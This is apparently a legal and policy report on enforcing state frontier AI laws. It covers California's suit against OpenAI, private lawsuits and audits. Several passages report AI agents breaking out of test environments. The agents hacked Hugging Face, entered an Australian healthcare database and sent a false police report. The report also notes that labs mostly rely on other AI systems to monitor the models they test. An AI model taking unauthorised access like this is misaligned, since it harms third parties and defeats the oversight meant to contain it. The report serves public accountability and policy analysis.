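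OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. The company also promised to keep working with Bonta's office. Lecher (2026) reports in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that in August the company had announced more isolated test environments, restrictions on internet access, and much more computing power for monitoring.

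The complaint that OpenAI has been singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed unauthorised access by their own systems, and Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But a practice can be unfair even if the whole industry shares it, and OpenAI may not remain the only target. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reports that Bonta said in September that his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. The case is less than three weeks old, and the state has yet to prove its allegations.

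### Why the state did not sue under SB 53

The first page of the complaint cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, and the penalties the state requests are those in the UCL, so the state does not appear to have brought a separate claim under SB 53. The state could still argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 and so engaged in an "unlawful" practice under the UCL. The first page does not show whether it makes that argument.

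The choice is surprising at first, because SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks and for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Bonta's allegations closely resemble both. SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is 400 times the UCL penalty for one defendant.

But an SB 53 claim would be harder to prove. The state would have to connect a misleading statement to catastrophic risk or to compliance with the framework, and OpenAI could reply that it had spoken in good faith and on reasonable grounds. To punish a breach of the framework, the state would need to show exactly what OpenAI had promised and what it did instead, which requires internal records the state says OpenAI has withheld. Under the UCL, the state can argue more simply that OpenAI told the public its testing was safe when it was not.

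SB 53's penalty provision also allows only monetary penalties, and Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works. The state may have other, undisclosed reasons for not suing under SB 53, and it could ask to add a claim once discovery produces more evidence. The absence of an SB 53 claim so far suggests that state lawyers found a general consumer law more useful than the statute written for frontier AI. It does not mean that OpenAI complied with SB 53.

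### Suits and inquiries in other states

Florida sued OpenAI first. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation on 9 April 2026 and filed a complaint on 1 June. PPC Land (2026) describes ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's UCL figure, along with damages, disgorgement and court orders. Unlike California, it is also suing Altman personally.

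In the Florida case, the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for children despite knowing of harms to users that included suicides. By the time California sued, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harms of this kind. Boone reports that the states allege the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. A win for these states could force changes to a product but would settle little about how developers must test unreleased models.

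On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, 15 attorneys general from other states wrote to the company. In their letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), they faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. According to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office), the coalition told the company to preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show that it could run them safely.

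A letter like this has no legal force of its own, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving a demand to preserve it can face penalties in court. Alabama went further on 21 August, when *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena and an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

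None of the 15 states has a frontier AI law. Their attorneys general are relying on consumer protection and data privacy statutes, which they can use even though OpenAI is based elsewhere. A developer's safety claims can therefore have legal consequences far beyond California, New York and Illinois, and a company may have to answer many overlapping demands under different laws.

### Expertise, politics and delay

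A frontier AI case requires people who can read agents' activity logs and judge whether a test environment was secure. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The Criterion AI describes a bill that would require his office to build up its AI expertise, and reports that Bonta was going ahead without the bill. These plans suggest that the office did not yet have enough specialists. For the Hugging Face breach, it could draw on the outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research and on a long report by OpenAI, but it will not always have such help.

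Outside lawyers, like those Florida hired, can fill part of the gap. But they cannot easily replace engineers, and the best-qualified engineers often work for the companies under investigation or hope to. California's complaint lists eight staff lawyers under Bonta's name, which is a small team for supervising an industry, though a respectable one for a single case.

Elections give attorneys general a reason to favour cases that voters will notice. The Florida Attorney General's Office advertised its lawsuit as "first-in-the-nation" five months before the election for that office. Most of the state suits against OpenAI concern harm to children and other users, which deserves attention and is easy to explain to voters. Few voters would notice a framework that omits one of SB 53's ten topics. If attorneys general bring only dramatic cases, developers will have little reason to fear a penalty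 for the routine violations that the frontier AI laws mostly cover.

Political ambition can also lead to more enforcement. Attorneys general in both parties have pursued OpenAI, and large technology companies are popular targets. Bonta filed suit 13 days after California's election, so he was not simply trying to win votes in it.

Delay is a more serious weakness. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI announced that its models had caused the breach. That is fast for a complex investigation, but a judgment could still take years. AI development moves much faster. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and ended the pause on 1 October, the day after Bonta served his subpoena. By the time a court rules on how OpenAI tested its models in July 2026, the company will probably have replaced both the models and the test environment.

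The state also depends on the company for information. Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI has answered their subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, containing only "high-level descriptions" of some incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A judge may have to decide which description is fairer, but the dispute shows how slow a subpoena can be when a company contests it.

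Still, the public knows the figure of more than 80 incidents only because of the investigation. Discovery should produce more information, because a judge can punish a party that withholds evidence. Suing before the investigation was complete may therefore have been a sensible way to continue it.

### The agreement over OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta could also influence OpenAI through his role supervising California's charities, because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI when it wanted to restructure its for-profit business. He investigated for a year and a half. In October 2025 he announced concessions under which OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

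The concessions are part of a binding agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, says that the agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. SB 53 does not require this. Bonta could obtain it because OpenAI wanted him not to oppose the restructuring, and companies that need something from an official will often promise more than the law requires.

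The agreement did not prevent the Hugging Face breach about nine months later, and someone has to check that OpenAI keeps its promises. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition of nonprofits has asked Bonta to evaluate whether the OpenAI Foundation is honouring the agreement and is independent enough to oversee the company. The arrangement is also hard to repeat with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, because they did not grow out of a California-supervised charity and Bonta has no similar leverage over them.

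### Federal preemption

Congress could take away much of this power. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule known as preemption, and the Trump administration wants to use it against state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. According to CSIS, the White House recommended a light-touch national law in March 2026 that would preempt existing and future state AI legislation.

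The executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal law or with the Constitution, for instance by interfering with commerce between states. A ruling against SB 53 would have little effect on Bonta's present suit, because the UCL and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business.

Developers can also go to court without waiting for an attorney general to sue them. In late 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj, xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and the First by compelling it to speak. By July 2026 the case had reached the federal appeals court for the western states, where the Open Markets Institute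 (2026) joined a brief defending the law. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI also sued Colorado's attorney general in April 2026 over that state's AI Act.

A victory for xAI could endanger SB 53, which also compels developers to publish information. SB 53 would be easier to defend against a trade-secret claim, because it allows redactions. A suit over misleading safety claims would be safer still, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

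A federal statute could do more than any of these lawsuits, but its effect on attorneys general would depend on its wording. If it preempted only laws written for frontier models, it would void the penalties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but suits like Bonta's could continue. If it preempted any state law as applied to the development of AI models, those suits might end too. Congress could instead set federal duties and let state attorneys general enforce them, as it did for children's online privacy. That would keep the existing enforcers and give developers a single set of rules.

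The worst outcome for enforcement would be a law that removed state penalties without creating a federal enforcer. Federal oversight of frontier models was still weak in mid-2026. CSIS reports that an executive order in June set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release.

The federal campaign had not stopped the states by early December 2026. Bonta's suit was pending, California lawmakers had drafted stronger rules for the new session, and the New York and Illinois laws were weeks from taking effect.

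## Private rights of action

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same San Francisco court. Like the state, they relied on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). They could not seek SB 53's penalties, which are available only to the Attorney General. A private right of action under SB 53 would have let them sue over violations of the Act itself.

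### How legislators design a right to sue

A legislature that creates a private right of action has to decide who may sue and what injury they must show. It can let anyone sue, or only customers, employees, competitors or people whom the violation affected. Some statutes require a financial loss, while others treat the violation itself as sufficient injury.

Actual damages compensate a loss that the plaintiff proves. Statutory damages are a fixed sum, which helps plaintiffs whose loss is real but small or hard to measure. In a class action, where one plaintiff sues on behalf of many people, a modest fixed sum per person can add up to billions of dollars.

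In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, so few people would spend $100,000 to recover $1,000. Fee-shifting makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers as well as its own. A legislature can also keep the government involved by requiring plaintiffs to notify it before they sue or by letting an official take over the case.

Four existing laws combine these choices in different ways:

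| | UCL, private suits | Illinois biometric privacy law | Clean Water Act | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Anyone who lost money or property through the practice | Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation | Anyone whose interests the pollution may harm | Almost anyone who knows of fraud against the federal government |
| Injury to the plaintiff | Economic loss, however small | The violation is enough in state court | A threatened interest, such as use of a river | None |
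| What a winner can get | Court orders and repayment | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual damages if higher | Court orders, and penalties that go to the US Treasury | 15% to 30% of what the government recovers |
| Fee-shifting | Not under the UCL itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government's role | None | None | Receives 60 days' notice and can block the suit by suing first | Can take over the case |

### Private suits under the frontier AI laws

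SB 53's penalty clause, as Public.Law reproduces it, mentions only suits by the Attorney General. Safety staff can sue over retaliation, but the Act gives no claim to a customer or a member of the public.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* provides that nothing in the RAISE Act creates a private right of action, and Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* has a nearly identical clause. California's Act has no comparable disclaimer, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

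These clauses stop a court from inferring a right to sue from the statute, but they do not cancel rights that exist under other laws. The Illinois Act expressly preserves remedies under existing law. New York's section lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk, a defence that would matter most in a suit brought by injured people.

Some Illinois legislators were open to private suits. An AI privacy bill introduced in the General Assembly in the same session would have let any user "aggrieved" by a violation sue.

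The European Union's AI Act contains no general right to claim damages. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes enforcement as divided between national authorities and the EU's AI Office. Individuals can complain to a national authority, which decides what to do. However, Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce in court on behalf of consumers. These organisations can seek an order to stop a violation or compensation for the people it harmed. This makes the EU somewhat more open to private enforcement than the three American states.

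European victims may soon find it easier to sue after an injury. A new EU directive on product liability covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court must presume a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

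### Suing under consumer law

Because California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers violations of almost any other law, private plaintiffs can sometimes use it to "borrow" a law that gives them no right to sue. In the California Supreme Court's *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers accused a bank of breaking a federal disclosure law after Congress had repealed the right to sue under it. The court let them proceed under the UCL because they sought the UCL's own remedies and Congress had left room for consistent state laws. The court's general rule is that another provision must actually "bar" a UCL suit to prevent it.

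Plaintiffs appear to have the better argument that SB 53 does not bar private UCL suits. A developer would argue that the words "only by the Attorney General" do bar them, and Seyfarth, a law firm that defends employers, reads *Rose* as accepting that legislators can rule out UCL suits if they intend to. But SB 53's words restrict who may recover a civil penalty, which private UCL plaintiffs cannot obtain anyway. California's legislature has also written much clearer bars. Its 2018 consumer privacy law, unlike SB 53, states that violations may not be the basis for a private suit under any other law, apart from certain data breaches.

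Private plaintiffs would still have to show standing, a personal stake that entitles them to sue. Until 2004, anyone could sue on behalf of the general public under California's Unfair Competition Law. Voters ended that with Proposition 64, whose supporters complained of "shakedown lawyers" acting as if they were the attorney general, according to Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 17204*, a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property as a result of the unfair practice.

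Customers can meet this test if a false claim persuaded them to buy. The California Supreme Court allowed a suit by people who had bought locks with a false "Made in U.S.A." label, although the locks worked. Someone who paid for an AI subscription because the developer promised outside safety tests could make a similar argument. The plaintiff would have to show that the promise influenced the purchase, though, and few subscribers read safety frameworks.

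Advocacy groups can also base a suit on diverted staff time. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (Evans, 2023), a unanimous court held that such time can count as lost money or property. The association estimated that it had diverted 200 to 250 hours of staff time to respond to an insurer's policy on referrals. Diverting staff time gives an organisation standing if it did so in pursuit of a genuine, existing mission and not for the lawsuit itself. An AI safety group whose staff spent weeks warning the public about a developer's broken promise might therefore have standing.

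A private plaintiff who wins can get an injunction (a court order to do or stop something) or restitution (repayment of money), but not damages or civil penalties. Refunding a $20 subscription would not trouble a large developer, but an order to run the tests it had promised might.

### The nonprofits' suit

According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the nonprofits want the court to stop the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best each had on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI from autonomously conducting research aimed at more capable AI.

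Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents in which AI agents allegedly entered an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

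Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety and control problems persuasive but thinks the case for this injunction is much harder to make. A judge would have to decide which systems count as "more capable" and supervise most of an industry under a general business statute. An order to publish a missing report or follow a specific commitment in a framework would require much less of a court.

Some private plaintiffs want less caution. In September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. If these subscribers and the plaintiffs who want more caution both won, some of the same companies would owe compensation for slowing down together and be under court orders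 to stop.

New York's consumer law is narrower than California's. A 2025 bill would have let private plaintiffs sue over unfair and abusive practices and recover $1,000 in statutory damages in addition to their actual losses. The final Act dropped both provisions, according to Inside Class Actions' *New York Passes the FAIR Business Practices Act* (2025). Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* reports that an amendment of 27 March 2026 confirmed that private plaintiffs may sue over deception, but only the attorney general may sue over unfair or abusive conduct. A New Yorker could therefore challenge a false safety claim aimed at consumers, but could not sue over careless testing unless the developer had misrepresented it.

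Investors may be better placed to sue than subscribers. Federal securities law lets shareholders sue over misleading statements that cost them money, and a fall in the share price after an AI incident could give them a measurable loss. But shareholders are concerned with the value of their shares, which a developer's neglect of safety may not affect for years.

### Negligence suits after an injury

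Someone injured by an AI system can sue for negligence without relying on a frontier AI law. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm. The plaintiff can recover damages, which California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) does not allow.

A breach of SB 53 could help to prove carelessness. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if four conditions hold:

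1. The defendant violated a statute or regulation.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The injury was of a kind that the law was designed to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the group that the law was designed to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a reasonable person would have. Illinois courts similarly treat violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, but not conclusive proof.

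Suppose a developer's framework promises constant monitoring of agents, the developer switches the monitoring off, and an agent disables a hospital's computers, causing a patient's death. The family could cite the broken promise in court. The developer would reply that the legislature designed SB 53 to prevent catastrophes, and that a single death is not one. A jury might still treat the framework as good evidence of what the company considered careful.

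SB 53's paperwork duties would help plaintiffs much less. Filing an incident report late breaks the law, but the delay rarely causes the injury, which has already happened. A missing transparency report is also hard to connect to a particular person's loss.

Businesses may also be unable to recover purely economic losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court denied such recovery to businesses that lost customers when residents moved away because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. Courts could likewise reject claims from companies that lost revenue because an AI agent disabled someone else's network.

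Private claims for actual harm are nevertheless increasing. In October 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported five private complaints against OpenAI alongside eight new state suits. Harm to individual users gives these plaintiffs an obvious reason to sue, which most violations of a catastrophic-risk law do not provide.

### Why few violations produce a plaintiff

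A developer that skips a promised test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons may expose millions of people to a slightly higher risk. Usually no harm follows, so nobody has medical bills or property damage to show a court. If the company tells no one, those people do not know they were exposed.

Federal courts are especially strict about suits by people who have not been injured. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to businesses. The risk that it might later send the others' reports was not enough. State courts do not have to follow this rule, and state legislatures can let people sue without an injury. New York and Illinois chose not to do so for frontier AI.

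A lawsuit that can be brought only after harm occurs comes too late to stop a catastrophe, and there may be nobody able to compensate the victims. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes a warning in Anthropic's registration statement for its share offering that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. A company that expects to go bankrupt after a disaster has less reason to fear the damages, since it cannot pay more than it owns.

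### Biometric privacy in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas have similar laws that require a company to inform people and obtain their consent before it collects their fingerprints, face scans or other biometric data. Illinois lets the people affected sue, while in Texas only the attorney general can enforce the law. Their enforcement records offer a rare chance to compare the two approaches.

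| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2008 | In its present form since 2009 |
| Who sues | People whose data a company collected unlawfully | Attorney general only |
| Amount per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless | Up to $25,000 |
| First major action | 2015, against Facebook | 2022, against Meta, Facebook's parent |
| Settlement with Facebook or Meta | $650 million, approved in 2021 | $1.4 billion, in 2024 |
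| Settlement with Google | $100 million, in 2022 | $1.375 billion, in 2025, covering other privacy claims too |

Private plaintiffs brought a major case seven years after the Illinois law passed, while Texas took about thirteen years to bring one under its own law. Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system, after the Illinois settlement but before Texas had sued. The company was under many other pressures at the time, so the settlement may not have been decisive.

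Texas obtained larger sums, but it also has well over twice as many residents. The Facebook and Meta settlements were close per resident, at about $51 in Illinois and $47 in Texas. In Illinois, about 1.6 million people claimed a share and the lawyers received $97.5 million, while in Texas the payment went to the state. Texas also benefited from suing after years of private litigation had shown how Facebook's system worked and what the company would pay.

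An unused law can still influence a cautious company. In 2018, Google offered a feature that matched users' selfies with paintings but withheld it from Illinois and Texas, apparently because of those states' biometric laws. Texas did not bring its first case under its law until 2022.

The Illinois law also became a warning about statutory damages. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a person could sue over a violation without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Suits multiplied, many of them against employers that used fingerprint scanners as time clocks. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (February 2023), the same court ruled 4–3 that every scan was a new violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers.

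The majority noted that judges could award less and invited the legislature to reconsider. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million. On 2 August 2024, Illinois amended its law so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data by the same method. Private suits continue under the amended law, but much less money is at stake in each.

A comparison of two states is weak evidence about private suits in general, because the amounts, the wording and the political climate all differed, and Illinois gave plaintiffs unusually generous terms. It suggests that private plaintiffs act sooner and reach many more defendants, but that a determined attorney general can recover just as much from a very large company. The comparison is less informative about frontier AI, because a developer's failure to test a model for dangerous capabilities usually has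 no identifiable victim, whereas millions of Facebook users could point to their own face scans.

### Citizen suits under the Clean Water Act

Water pollution law comes closer to that problem, because it lets people sue before anyone has proved damage to their health or property. The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires a factory or sewage plant to have a permit that limits what it may discharge into a river. The permit holder samples its own wastewater and files the results with the regulator in public reports, usually every month.

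A local group can compare a company's pollution reports with its permit. If the permit allows 10 units of a pollutant and the company reported 14, the company has documented its own violation, and courts generally accept such a report as strong evidence. Before suing, the group must give the company and the authorities 60 days' notice. It cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the same violation in court. A group that wins can obtain a court order and its legal fees, but any penalties go to the US Treasury.

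To have standing to sue over river pollution, plaintiffs still need a connection to the river. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a waste company had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times. The trial judge found no proven harm to the environment, but the Supreme Court allowed the suit because local people had reasonably stopped swimming, fishing or walking in or near the river.

Frontier AI laws borrowed self-reporting from regimes like this one but left out the parts that make citizen suits easy to prove. A permit contains numbers that a regulator has approved, while a developer's framework may contain only a description of its approach. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are confidential. An unreleased model also has no equivalent of the people living beside a polluted river, who can show that the pollution affects them.

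Citizen suits could replace public enforcement instead of adding to it if regulators stopped inspecting plants that private groups were already watching. Cutting those inspections could sensibly save money, but it could also be a loss if inspectors would have found things that the companies' reports left out. None of the three frontier AI laws provides for routine state inspections, so citizen suits would have few inspections to replace.

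### Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act

Insiders can prove things that public reports conceal. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, conclude that outsiders can rarely verify a developer's description of its training data by examining the finished model. They suggest that people who know the description is wrong, such as data workers or vendors, may have to prompt any check. The same is probably true of many claims about safety tests.

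The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to stop fraud by suppliers to the Union army, gives whistleblowers a financial reason to act. A whistleblower files a suit in the government's name and keeps it secret while the Justice Department investigates. If the Department takes over the case, the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone for 25% to 30%. Defendants found liable owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

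Whistleblowers filed 979 suits under the False Claims Act in fiscal year 2024. The Justice Department recovered more than $2.9 billion under the Act that year, including over $2.4 billion from cases whistleblowers had started.

The False Claims Act already covers some false self-certifications. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity director at the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misrepresented its compliance with security rules in federal contracts. The government declined to take over the case, and Markus continued it. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, during the trial, and Markus received $2.61 million.

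An AI developer that sold models to a federal agency and lied about required safety tests could face a similar suit. But the lie must matter to the government's decision to pay, so a breach of SB 53 would not be enough by itself. The False Claims Act also does not cover a developer that misleads only the public.

California's legislature could let an employee sue for SB 53's civil penalty in the state's name. The employee would not need to show a personal injury, because the claim would belong to the state. California already allows similar suits over workplace violations under its Private Attorneys General Act of 2004. The federal model, in which whistleblowers sue for the United States, faces a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that these whistleblowers wield executive power without a proper appointment. The government appealed, and other courts have upheld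 the arrangement.

### Arguments for and against more private suits

Supporters of private suits argue against leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. Private plaintiffs do not have to win elections or depend on one office's small staff, and together they have more lawyers than any state office could hire.

Opponents reply that private lawyers have their own bias, towards cases that pay. Many suits under Illinois's biometric privacy law concerned time clocks rather than the face recognition systems of powerful companies. Awarding a fixed sum for every paragraph missing from a safety framework might produce the same kind of litigation. Supporters can answer that legislators control this incentive and could limit suits to serious violations, or send penalties to the government and let successful plaintiffs recover only their legal fees, as the Clean Water Act does.

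Settlement pressure is the opponents' best-documented concern. A company facing a claim for $17 billion may settle even if it expects to win, because a loss could destroy it. White Castle eventually paid less than a thousandth of its estimate, which suggests that such figures can greatly exaggerate the real cost, but most companies would not want to rely on that. The 2024 amendment shows that a cap can remove much of the pressure without abolishing private suits. That amendment came sixteen years after the original law, but legislators writing a new law could include a cap from the start.

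Private suits could also produce conflicting rulings on terms such as a "compliant" framework. Appeals courts eventually settle such disputes within a state, but Illinois companies waited fifteen years to learn that each scan counted as a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy law. Supporters of private suits point out that attorneys general could also conflict, since three of them will soon enforce nearly identical laws, and that a term stays uncertain if no court ever interprets it.

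The most important objection for self-certification is that private suits could make developers more guarded. SB 53 depends on companies describing their safety practices, and plaintiffs could accuse them of breaking any specific promise they make. Company lawyers already have a reason to prefer vague frameworks, and thousands of potential plaintiffs would strengthen it. Supporters can reply that a promise nobody can enforce is worth little, and that minimum standards for frameworks would prevent developers from making them vague.

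A narrow right to sue could avoid some of this damage. It might allow suits only over missing documents, knowingly false statements and deliberate breaches of a framework, and only after 60 days' notice to the company and the Attorney General. A developer that found its own mistake and corrected it within that period would face no private suit. Outside groups could enforce the publication duties using public documents alone, but they would still need an insider or access to a company's records to prove that it had invented a test result.

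## Audits by regulators and independent auditors

An auditor is an outsider who can see a developer's internal records, such as the results of its safety tests. SB 53 does not require developers to hire one, because California's legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Outsiders can still examine a developer in other ways. In the European Union, a public body has the legal power to do so. Illinois will require developers to hire a private auditor from 2028. A developer can also invite outside reviewers, as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face.

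| | Public body: the EU's AI Office | Private auditor required by law: Illinois | Reviewer admitted by consent: METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The Office | The developer | The developer, if the reviewer agrees |
| Who pays | The public | The developer | Not OpenAI |
| Guaranteed access | Documents, information and the model itself | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Only what the two sides agree |
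| Who sees the report | The European Commission, which must protect confidential information | The public and the state, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| What follows an adverse finding | The Commission can require changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines | Nothing automatic, but the Attorney General may sue over a violation | Nothing automatic |

### What public bodies can demand

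The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over the technical documentation the Act makes it keep and any other information needed to judge whether the developer is complying.

If the documents do not settle the question, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to conduct the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means. A developer can be fined for refusing access or answering a request with misleading information,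 even if it has broken no other rule.

These powers let officials check a developer's claims without relying on the developer's account of its own tests. They had been in force for only four months by early December 2026, too short a time to judge how well the Office will use them. An evaluation by the Office would not automatically help an American attorney general, because the Commission must keep confidential information to itself.

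New York's closest equivalent is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that its first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, a lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. By mid-November DIGIT had opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

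Under the amended RAISE Act, DIGIT will receive incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and disclosure statements. It can decide what information a disclosure statement must contain. The New York State Senate text also lets it consider further reporting requirements, including more information after a critical safety incident and copies of frameworks sent directly to the office.

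A demanding official could learn a lot this way. DIGIT might require detailed test results instead of a summary. But the developer would still write the documents, and nothing in the Act lets officials enter the developer's premises, question its staff or test its models. Each developer must name three people to receive official inquiries, but the Act does not require them to answer.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have given New York's attorney general access to a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended Act has no clause entitling DIGIT to read the unredacted text.

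DIGIT's role could grow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad, and the department has long examined banks and insurers. But it would probably struggle to impose an audit requirement by regulation, because legislators removed a similar clause from the RAISE Act and a developer would argue that an agency cannot restore it.

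For now, a deeper investigation would fall to New York's attorney general, Letitia James, who announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. DIGIT must consider sending her office the incident reports and internal-use summaries it receives, where appropriate. Her lawyers could then use their general subpoena powers to seek the records behind a suspicious summary. California's emergency agency has no duty to consider sharing reports in this way.

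Large developers will pay DIGIT's costs in proportionate shares. The New York Department of Financial Services already funds all its work this way, through charges on the more than 3,000 financial institutions it regulates. Legislators therefore don't have to find money for expensive specialists. Officials could grow too close to the companies that fund them, but a developer cannot choose a friendlier regulator or withhold its share because it dislikes a finding. It is more likely that developers will lobby for a small office, since so few companies split the bill.

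### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois will require developers to hire private auditors. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* called this requirement contentious among some industry groups.

A large frontier developer must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first report until late 2028 or 2029.

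The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly text, which covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risk assessments and the ban on false statements. The ban matters most here because the auditor has to check whether the developer's public claims match its private records. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. An auditor who found an unreported incident while examining the developer's procedures could still mention it.

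The developer chooses and pays the auditor, subject to several conditions:

- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
- The fee may not depend on the audit's results.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.
- The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

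These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, such as a bonus for a favourable report, but leave others possible. A developer can hire the same auditor every year, or drop one it finds too critical. An auditor's staff can go straight to jobs with the developer. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer other services. No state body licenses auditors or checks their work, and no generally accepted standards exist yet for auditing frontier AI safety.

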